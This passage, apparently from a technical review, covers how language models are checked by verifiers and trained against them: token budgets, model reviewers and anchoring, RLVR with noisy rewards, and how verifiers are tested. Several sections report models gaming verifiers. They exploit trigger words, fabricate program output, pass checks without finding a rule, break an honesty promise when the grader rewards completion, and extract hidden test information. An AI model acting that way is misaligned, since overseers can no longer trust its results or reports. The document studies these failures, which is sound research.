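| GSM8K | Short attempt | 93.4% | 1,180 | – |
| GSM8K | Short attempt, always check | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.3% |
| GSM8K | Short attempt, selective check | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
| GSM8K | Long attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | Short attempt | 76.5% | 2,234 | – |
| CommonsenseQA | Short attempt, always check | 72.3% | 4,794 | 5.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Vote over five attempts | 78.4% | 11,343 | 1.6% |

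On MATH500, selective checking and the longer attempt were equally accurate within the margin of error, but the longer attempt used 28% fewer tokens. On GSM8K, the longer attempt used fewer tokens than the short one. A higher token limit uses no extra tokens when the model finishes early, and it avoids the extra call that the system otherwise makes to extract an answer from unfinished reasoning.

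A check changes accuracy in only two ways, by fixing wrong answers and by spoiling right ones:

change in accuracy = fixes − harmful flips

Checking every answer on MATH500 raised accuracy by 16.5 points even though it changed 2.2% of answers from right to wrong, so it must have corrected 18.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it corrected only about 1.8% of answers and changed 5.9% from right to wrong. In one case, the model correctly answered a question about where a heifer's master lives, then switched to a wrong answer after the check.

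On MATH500, the check helped mainly by giving truncated attempts room to finish, and few of its fixes came from finding mistakes. The short attempt hit its token limit on 45.4% of the problems. Only 11.9% of these truncated attempts were right, and the check raised that to 48.7%. Among attempts that finished normally, 98.2% were already right, and checking them lowered accuracy to 97.8%, so the whole gain came from the truncated attempts. On GSM8K, only 38 of the 1,319 attempts were truncated, so a check had little to repair.

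This also explains why the classifier did little better than a simple formula based on facts such as whether the attempt had finished and how long it was. The formula reached 75.9% on MATH500, and the classifier reached 76.3%.

Still, the check helped more than plain continuation. The model got 48.7% of its truncated attempts right with the check, compared with 43.0% when it merely continued from them and looked over its work. The check also caught some errors in finished work. For example, when asked for the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, the model first gave a wrong answer and then corrected it to 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10.

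Dip and colleagues advise developers to set the length of the first attempt before adding checks, and then to check selectively if they need a record of the checks or want to limit harmful flips. That seems right for the model they tested, though the evidence is narrow. They used one small generator that checked its own work, which is the weakest kind of checking in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The main comparison also leaves out a long first attempt followed by a selective check, and includes no long attempt on CommonsenseQA.

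### Rewriting or starting again

Many methods ask a model to criticise and rewrite its answer. If one solution takes 300 tokens and three rounds of criticism and rewriting bring the total to 1,600, the same tokens would be enough for a vote over five solutions, so the rewritten answer should be compared with the result of that vote rather than with the first draft.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven methods with voting at equal token use, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. He sampled 16 solutions to every question and calculated the accuracy of voting over different numbers of them, which gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. He then compared each method with the point on the curve that matched its measured token use.

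In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than the vote. In ten of them the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the model inspected its own output. Methods that used self-inspection did worse than the vote in all 18 of their comparisons, although many of the differences were small enough to be chance.

When a model read eight of its own solutions and picked the best, it scored lower than a majority vote, which takes the most common answer among the same eight, but the gap shrank as the models grew. The vote led by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two tests for the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, and those smaller gaps could be chance. Rewriting, by contrast, still trailed the vote by 3.6 to 10.1 points at 7 billion parameters.

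In Reflexion, a model judges its own answer and tries again only if it thinks the answer is wrong. This method failed without any visible sign with the smallest model, which judged all its answers to be right and so never tried again. The method added a question but changed no answers. Developers who let a model decide when to check should log how often it does.

These results seem to conflict with Sharma and Chopra's, where building on earlier attempts nearly always beat voting. The models may explain the difference. Mirzaei used small models without reasoning training, which are poor at spotting their own errors, and refinement can help only if the model notices that something is wrong. The instructions also differed, and asking for criticism may lead a model to change a correct answer. Neither study used an outside verifier.

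### A second model as reviewer

A company with access to two models might have one model answer a question and the other review the answer. The reviewer reads the question and the full answer, then writes the final answer itself, which is more than a verifier does when it only accepts, rejects or scores an answer.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this using 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They formed 48 pairs and tested each model in a pair as both generator and reviewer, for 96 combinations in total. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and logical or scientific reasoning, and programs graded all the answers.

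Qwen3-8B solved about 81% of the mathematics problems by itself, but using it to review Llama-3.1-8B's answers gave only 74%. Review looks excellent when compared with Llama alone, which solved 41%, because it added 33 points. Using Qwen3-8B alone would have solved more problems and meant paying for one call instead of two.

Only nine of the 96 combinations beat the stronger of the two models working alone. In eight of the nine, the weaker model was the reviewer, and the two were usually close in ability. On average, the final answers were 3.1 points less accurate than the stronger model alone when the stronger model reviewed, and 1.6 points less accurate when the weaker one did.

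This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model from another family makes the best checker. They measured how much verification improved on the generator alone, and their verifiers could only accept or reject answers. A strong model can greatly improve a weak generator's results by checking them and still be more useful as the generator.

### Anchoring

The reviewers lost accuracy because they tended to follow the answer they were reviewing, an effect called *anchoring*. For example, one question asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of primes, and there are 11 primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B got 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote the correct limit of 31, copied the list that stopped at 29, and answered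 10.

Zhang and Shrestha looked at all the questions that the generator got wrong but the reviewer could solve alone. After review, the final answer was right on only 40% of them when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. In most of the other cases, the final answer was the generator's wrong answer.

The models also reviewed their own work with the same prompt, to test whether a second pass alone would make them drop right answers. In mathematics, they kept 467 of the 468 right answers that the other model had missed. They kept only 306 when they reviewed the other model's solutions, so the loss came from reading those solutions.

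Telling the reviewer to solve the problem first did not help. The reviewer kept 55% of these right answers under the new prompt, compared with 61% under the original. When it committed to the right answer first, it kept that answer in 143 of 144 cases. But the generator's solution was already in its input, and it often committed to that answer instead of the one it would have found alone. In mathematics, it often did not commit to an answer before reviewing.

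### Choosing between two independent answers

In every pair, the weaker model solved some questions that the stronger one missed. Always choosing the better of their separate answers would have beaten the stronger model by about 7.5 points on average. Review loses most of this potential gain because the second model reads the first answer before writing its own, so the two answers are no longer independent.

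Zhang and Shrestha therefore had both models answer independently and trained a small classifier to choose between the answers. The classifier used only measurable features, such as each answer's length, the probabilities each model gave its own tokens, and whether the two answers agreed. The next table compares the methods with one call to the stronger model. Compute is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens read and written.

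| Method | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Cost compared with the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews weaker | −3.0 points | 2.8× |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | −1.6 points | 2.6× |
| Classifier chooses between separate answers | +1.2 points | 1.9× |

The classifier was not significantly less accurate than review in any pair. Its computing cost was also lower in every pair, because neither model had to read the other's solution. The costs are nearly equal, however, if a written token costs four times as much as one the model reads. An outside judging model that read both answers did better still, scoring 4.1 points above the stronger model, and cost 4 to 21 cents per 1,000 questions.

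Training the classifier requires questions with known answers. A rule that didn't need them, which chose the answer whose tokens had the higher average log-probability, did 3.7 points worse than the stronger model alone. A gain of 1.2 points is also small for nearly twice the computing. The main experiment did not test what the stronger model could have done with the same extra computing.

The main tests switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, or thinking mode, but a side experiment turned it on. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 414 without thinking and 482 with it, a gain of nearly 14 percentage points. Thinking also lengthened the model's reviews from about 800 tokens to between 2,900 and 4,000, so the two settings did not use equal amounts of computing. But the gain is so much larger than any from the second model that a developer should probably try thinking first.

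Thinking reduced anchoring without removing it. When Qwen3-8B reviewed the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 93% of the right answers that only it had found, up from 77%. When it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B, it still gave up a third of the right answers that only it had found, mostly replacing them with Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. In both cases the reviewed answers were about 3 points less accurate than Qwen3-8B's own. When both models in a pair used thinking, each solved 96–98% of the problems alone, which left too little room to measure any benefit from review.

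### Checking in order to withhold

The systems discussed so far answer every question. A company that would rather give no answer than a wrong one needs high precision. Checking lets a system withhold doubtful answers, and so does voting, if the system answers only when enough of the attempts agree.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) compared checking with longer thinking on 100 science questions from GPQA. In the checking system, one model rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification, and other models judge the steps. The system returns the answer only if every step passes, sometimes after repairs. The models had at most about 20 billion parameters.

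The first answers were right 56.3% of the time. Only 35% of attempts passed the check, and those answers were right 87.6% of the time. The system wrote 8.5 times as many tokens per question as a single attempt, so the fair comparison is with a vote over eight attempts. When the vote's threshold was set so that it also answered 35% of questions, its answers were right 82.9% of the time. The difference of 4.8 points has an uncertainty interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

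Many refusals had nothing to do with the quality of the answer and would mislead a user who took them as a sign that the answer was wrong. In a separate run of 100 questions, 88 ran to completion, and in 52 of those the first model never produced a valid set of steps for the judges to check.

For the computation it uses, the system also returns a proof that people can inspect. Outside models accepted only 61–68% of these proofs, although 87.6% of the answers were right. Gupta and colleagues had no human experts judge the proofs, so the outside models may have wrongly rejected some of them.

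### Long agent tasks

Voting is of little use when an agent repairs software, because two good repairs rarely consist of the same code. A good verifier can produce large gains by choosing between the attempts instead. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, and 68.2% when a verifier chose among eight attempts by predicting how each repair would do in testing. Two older verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with the same attempts, so most of the gain depended on the quality of the verifier.

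The verifier can be far smaller than the agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters trained on detailed records of where agents had gone wrong. By picking the best of several attempts, Scout reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 81.8% and 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, reached 84.3% and 75.8% when picking from the same attempts.

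Neither comparison used equal compute. Eight attempts use eight times as much compute as one, even before any checking, and a single agent might also have improved with that much.

Studies differ on whether agents keep improving when they are given more tokens. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, made agents keep working on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks until they had used a set number of tokens. Scores usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and some agents got worse from the start. Agents sometimes failed tasks with a large budget that they had solved with a smaller one. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, scores kept rising up to much larger budgets. Those tests used newer models, and in half of the runs the model was told whether its submissions were right, so both findings may be correct.

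In Li and colleagues' tests, two agents scored higher at every budget, especially on coding, when GPT-5 criticised their work as they went along. Their scores still eventually levelled off or declined, as they had without the feedback. GPT-5 is a stronger model than either agent, so part of the gain may reflect what it could have done alone.

Sampling more attempts also had a limit. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt by about half, but the agents often failed to pick the successful attempt. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the agents' work than the agents themselves were. Li and colleagues suggest that models understand their own attempts better. However, for single verdicts they counted only how often a judge accepted successful attempts, so a model that approved nearly all its own work would score well.

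For search agents, *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) combines checking with longer reasoning within a fixed number of turns. The agent checks each candidate answer. It can also clear its record of a failing search and start again, because early mistakes otherwise accumulate as the search gets longer.

### From small models to the strongest ones

Some of the disadvantages of checking shrink as models improve. Mirzaei's smallest model did much worse when it chose among its own answers than when it used a vote, while his largest did about equally well with either method. In Singhi and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B needed only a prompt to check answers, and their checking matched a vote when given four times as much compute. The 8-billion-parameter model needed eight times as much, even after training. A more accurate verifier also needs fewer checks per solution, which lowers *V* in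 the compute formula.

Anchoring may persist in much stronger models. Zhang and Shrestha cite a 2026 test of commercial coding agents by Xiang and colleagues, in which review by Claude raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 71.6% to 89.7%, slightly below the 91.4% that Claude reached alone. This result comes from only one pair of agents on one kind of task, but it matches the pattern in the smaller models.

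Whether checking or longer reasoning is better also depends on how long the model already reasons. Commercial models often gain a lot between their low and high effort settings and little after that, and *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found similar saturation points in open models. A customer at a low setting should therefore probably raise it before paying for checks. At the highest settings, the money may be better spent on a second attempt and a verifier to choose between the two answers.

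The price of the verifier can matter more than the choice between checking and thinking longer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared several commercial models as judges of the same set of agents' work, using the same method. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 97% of its verdicts and cost $298 for the whole set. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company, was right in 95% and cost $7.80.

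## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a verifier?

The model gets better at producing whatever the verifier accepts. Training against accurate verifiers largely created today's reasoning models. If the verifier makes random mistakes, the model usually learns more slowly. If the verifier accepts a kind of wrong answer that the model can learn to produce, the reward can keep rising while true accuracy stalls or collapses.

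### One training step by hand

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in early 2025, and Gupta and Joshi write that it is now the basis of most open reasoning models. The usual training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.

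Suppose a model makes four attempts at the apple problem, and they end in 9, 29, 3 and 49. An answer matcher gives the first a reward of 1 and the others 0. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The right attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training adjusts the model's weights to make every token in the right attempt more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the size of each attempt's advantage. On the next attempt, the model is slightly more likely to subtract the lunch and then add the purchase.

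The verifier compares only the final answer with the reference answer, but the training update applies to the whole chain of thought. If attempts in which the model checks its work reach the right answer more often, training also reinforces the checking, even though nobody showed the model how to do it. The trained model can then check its work without the verifier, even on questions that have no reference answer.

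If all four attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. In the mathematical model of this process in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), learning is fastest on problems that the AI model solves about half the time, and can't start on problems it never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. The paper cites evidence that RLVR mainly raises the success rate of single attempts, while the range of problems that a model can solve given many attempts sometimes shrinks.

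### Rewarding attempts or copying traces

A developer can also teach a model to reason by training it to reproduce chains of thought that reached right answers, often from a stronger model. The model s1-32B, for example, learned from chains of thought written by one of Google's reasoning models.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in a mathematical set-up. One learner gets *n* successful traces from an expert, and the other gets *n* of the model's own attempts, each with a verdict. Both may then use up to *H* tokens on a new problem. An attempt earns a point for each token left in the budget once it has reached the solution, so the scoring favours speed as well as correctness. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, an attempt that reaches the solution after 400 scores about 600, and one that never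 reaches it scores 0.

The theorem concerns how far each learner falls short of the best expert that stays reasonably close to the original model. Leaving out constants:

- every copying method can fall short by at least *H* ÷ √*n*;
- a simple method that trains a verifier and then optimises against it falls short by at most *H* ÷ *n*.

If the training data grows in proportion to the token budget *H*, the shortfall from copying grows like √*H*, while the shortfall with a verifier stays constant. Quadrupling both the data and the budget would therefore roughly double the advantage of verification.

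This result depends on two conditions. The original model's solutions to a problem must vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer, which Setlur and colleagues call *heterogeneity*. The model must also have a reasonable chance of doing clearly better than its own average, which they call *anti-concentration*. Suppose half of a model's correct solutions take 200 tokens and the other half take 2,000. Training a model to copy both kinds doesn't teach it which to prefer, whereas training it with a reward favours the short ones. Copying works well when all the solutions are alike, and the verifier's verdicts are of little use if the model almost never beats its own average.

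Setlur and colleagues first tested this on a toy task that required GPT-2 XL to produce a hidden five-token sequence that depended on the problem. As the budget grew, copying fell further behind the expert. Reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert until large budgets, where the verifier became less accurate. When the researchers made the original model's solutions more uniform, copying did better than reinforcement learning.

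The experiments on MATH problems used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning required too much compute at large budgets, so the experiments used best-of-N with a trained verifier. Best-of-N matched the copying method with about an eighth of the tokens or a sixth of the training data. Copying was 2.1 percentage points better on the problems with the most uniform solutions, while best-of-N was 4.7 points better on those with the most varied solutions. Best-of-N also beat s1 with budget forcing on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME when both generated the same number of tokens.

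In the experiments on real mathematics, the verifier chose among finished answers, so the results support having a verifier more than they support RLVR itself. The experiments also stopped at about 16,000 tokens per problem, far below what the strongest models now use. The theorem shows that suitable base models exist, but not how large the advantage is for any particular one. Copying may also depend indirectly on verification, since the copied traces often come from a model that learned with rewards.

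### Random errors in the reward

A verifier with random errors rewards a right answer with a probability equal to its true positive rate, and a wrong answer with a probability equal to its false positive rate. Comparing attempts with the group average removes whatever reward the two have in common. Only the difference is left to learn from:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

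The *false negative rate* is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on the answer.

A verifier can be a better filter than another but a worse source of rewards, because precision depends on the ratio of the rates at which it accepts right and wrong answers, while learning depends on the difference between those rates, J. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A stricter one that accepts 30% and 1% is the better filter, but its J is only 0.29 because it leaves most right answers unrewarded.

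Rad and colleagues derive how quickly a model improves on one problem. If *w* is the chance that it answers wrongly, then in the simplest case

rate of change of *w* = −*η* × (J ÷ *σ*) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, *w* falls towards 0. When J is 0, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and when J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. The size of J mainly affects speed, so training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

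To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
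| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The verifier with a J of 0.7 still produced nearly three-quarters of the possible gain. At the same J, rewarding wrong answers did somewhat more harm than failing to reward right ones. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With that penalty, the theory predicts that a lower J leads to lower final accuracy, however long training lasts.

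Some models tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was higher, at 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning.

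The Qwen result may overstate how robust the method is. In another experiment in the review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. When researchers gave that model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Qwen2.5-7B is closely related and may have had the same advantage. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

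### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers make mistakes in patterns that a model can learn to trigger, whereas it can't learn to cause random errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of the effect on training. In one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tolerates false positives, and any cheating comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, RLVR amplifies cheating. Gupta and Joshi find that most of the conflict disappears once the studies are sorted by kind of error.

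In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, deliberately giving the verifier one flaw at a time.

| Flaw in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Slower learning while the model finds a way round the rule |
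| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

The verifier's wrong rejections did limited damage because the model could avoid them and still solve the problem. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector.

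Because the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger word, the model could earn the reward without solving the problem. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every attempt contained the word, nearly all received the same reward, so the advantages fell to 0 and learning stopped. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, and training reinforced the made-up outputs over real arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

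The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it started with fewer errors. Training with the one-sided verifier probably pushed the model's answers too high or too low.

Egashira and colleagues found that two better predictors are how often the model already produces the trigger and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. A common trigger leads to collapse if the answers containing it are worse, and to a stall if they are better. A rare trigger found in worse answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

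That may explain why some flawed verifiers do little harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak original tests for MBPP inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrong programs that passed the tests did not grow over 800 training steps.

Other models do pass the check without doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer rules such as "trains carrying red cars go east" from examples. The verifier tested only whether an answer labelled the given trains correctly. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed a direction for each train instead of finding a rule. Such a list passes the check but gives no direction for a new train. Models without this training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, did not take the shortcut. The models differ in other ways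 too, but the review also describes a training run against this kind of checker, in which reward and true performance diverged after about 250 steps.

Inputs crafted to win approval can also fool language-model verifiers. Higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not necessarily make a verifier harder to fool, because training the generator changes the answers the verifier receives. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers kept retraining the verifier as the generator improved.

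### Auditing verdicts during training

A developer who sees the reward rising can't tell from the training record whether the model is improving or exploiting the verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) for a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Whether an answer is right affects training only through the verdict, so a run in which every accepted answer is right can leave the same answers, rewards and model weights in its record as a run in which some are wrong. No monitor that uses only the record can distinguish the two runs. A person who reads the answers may spot the errors, but only with knowledge the verifier did not supply.

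Errors that the verifier accepts can also become more common over time, because the larger their share of accepted answers, the more they influence the next update. In a small simulation, accuracy rose when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. These results favour checking the verifier's verdicts early, before errors become common.

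Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. The method has three steps:

1. Someone or something reliable determines whether each audited answer is really right.
2. The system calculates the change in the model's weights that would make the audited errors less likely.
3. It removes the part of that change that would speed up or slow down the growth in the overall acceptance rate.

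If the audits cover the errors well enough, the remaining change moves probability from wrong answers that the verifier accepts to correct answers. Without the last step, the correction could also suppress correct answers that resemble the errors.

One experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so an answer that copied the hint would pass. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the answers passed but 2.2% were right. When training included audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were right. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

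Auditing a quarter of the work is still a lot when each piece takes an expert an hour to judge. The experiment also had perfectly accurate audits and one obvious shortcut, which a modest sample was bound to reveal. Rare or varied errors would be harder to correct.

Egashira and colleagues tried something simpler, replacing the flawed verifier with an exact one on some training steps. When they used the exact verifier on one step in ten, training that would have stalled was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact verifier on every second step, and the model usually still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

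Human examples can also supply some of the missing information. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to distinguish human solutions from the generator's. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the probability that a solution was human, so an answer had to pass the check and look human-written. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, while ordinary RLVR ended up exploiting the flaw. The method requires human solutions, and a wrong answer could still earn a high reward if it passed the check and looked human-written.

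### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn to work out what a grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning one verifier's flaws. When the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves just like one that pursues the developers' goal, so the reward can't distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what the models believed about the grader.

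Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code, and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. A second set swapped the preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. The more the copies' code diverged, each toward the style its documents said the grader preferred, the more the model was following the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise that as a test.

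To test the method, researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which one each version had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed little.

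One test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and completing its task. The documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
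| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it predicted the grader would reward. Its good behaviour under a grader that rewards honesty is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under a different grader or none.

The rise comes from one training run, and the method has side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. However, a separate comparison also found an increase. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

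Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of this behaviour in newer models. In training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness about 5% of the time. When the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Its rate of detected cheating was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up.

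## How is a verifier itself tested?

Researchers test a verifier on answers they already know are right or wrong. They count how many of each kind it accepts, because a verifier that accepts everything would look accurate overall when most answers are right. On hard mathematical proofs, many of the language models tested in 2025 and 2026 accepted nearly all the correct proofs but also a large share of the incorrect ones. A test score applies only to answers like those in the test, and a verifier often catches a smaller share of the errors made by a stronger generator.

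### Building a test

The answers used to test a verifier should come from real generators. For *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models each write 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They gave each verifier eight solutions per problem from each model, four right and four wrong where possible. Every problem had a known final answer, so programs could label most solutions, and language models rechecked those the programs rejected.

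Experts have to label the proofs used to test a verifier. A cheaper way to get wrong proofs is to insert errors into correct ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, each chosen to lower the score by a certain number of points. Researchers then know what is wrong and how serious it is, but a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes by itself.

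A test should give the verifier only the information it will have in use. If the verifier gets a reference solution during the test but not in use, its score will probably be too high.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. Verifier A accepts every answer. Verifier B accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Verifier A | Verifier B |
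|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 84.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82.5% |
| Balanced F1 | 0% | 82.4% |

By plain accuracy, the useless verifier wins. Balanced accuracy, which averages the two middle rows, gives it only 50%. *Balanced F1* combines the same two rates but stays close to the lower one:

balanced F1 = 2 × *T* × *R* ÷ (*T* + *R*)

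Here *T* is the share of right answers accepted and *R* is the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. A verifier that accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 10% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 54% but a balanced F1 of only 18%. A balanced F1 below 50% therefore means that the verifier strongly favors either accepting or rejecting answers, not that its verdicts are worse than guessing. A different threshold or prompt may partly correct this bias.

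The names of these measures vary between papers. Ordinary F1 uses precision and recall, and some papers count a detected error, not an accepted answer, as the positive result. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls accepting a bad proof a "false negative", which most work on filtering answers would call a false positive.

### Choosing a measure for the job

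| Use of the verifier | Most informative measure |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers | How often a right answer scores above a wrong one to the same task |
| Withholding doubtful answers | Both error rates at the chosen threshold, then precision and yield |
| Deciding which answers a person should review | Calibration |
| Prompting a revision | Change in final accuracy, harmful flips, and whether the stated faults are real |
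| Rewarding a model in training | J, and a search for errors that the model could exploit |

Ranking measures don't depend on a threshold, so they suit selection but don't measure how many wrong answers a gate would let through. The answers being ranked have to be for the same task, as Landesberg's results showed.

To test calibration, researchers group answers by score and compare each group's average score with its share of right answers. Calibration depends on the generator. Suppose a verifier is calibrated on a set in which half the answers are right. A score of 0.8 then means that the evidence multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4. If the evidence is equally strong for a new generator, 97% of the answers with that score are right when the generator is right 90% of the time, but only 50% are right when it is right 20% of the time.

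The most direct test is to run the whole system with and without the verifier. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a panel of language models that looks for faulty steps. Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model, wrote 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, and 80.0% had the right answer. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers.

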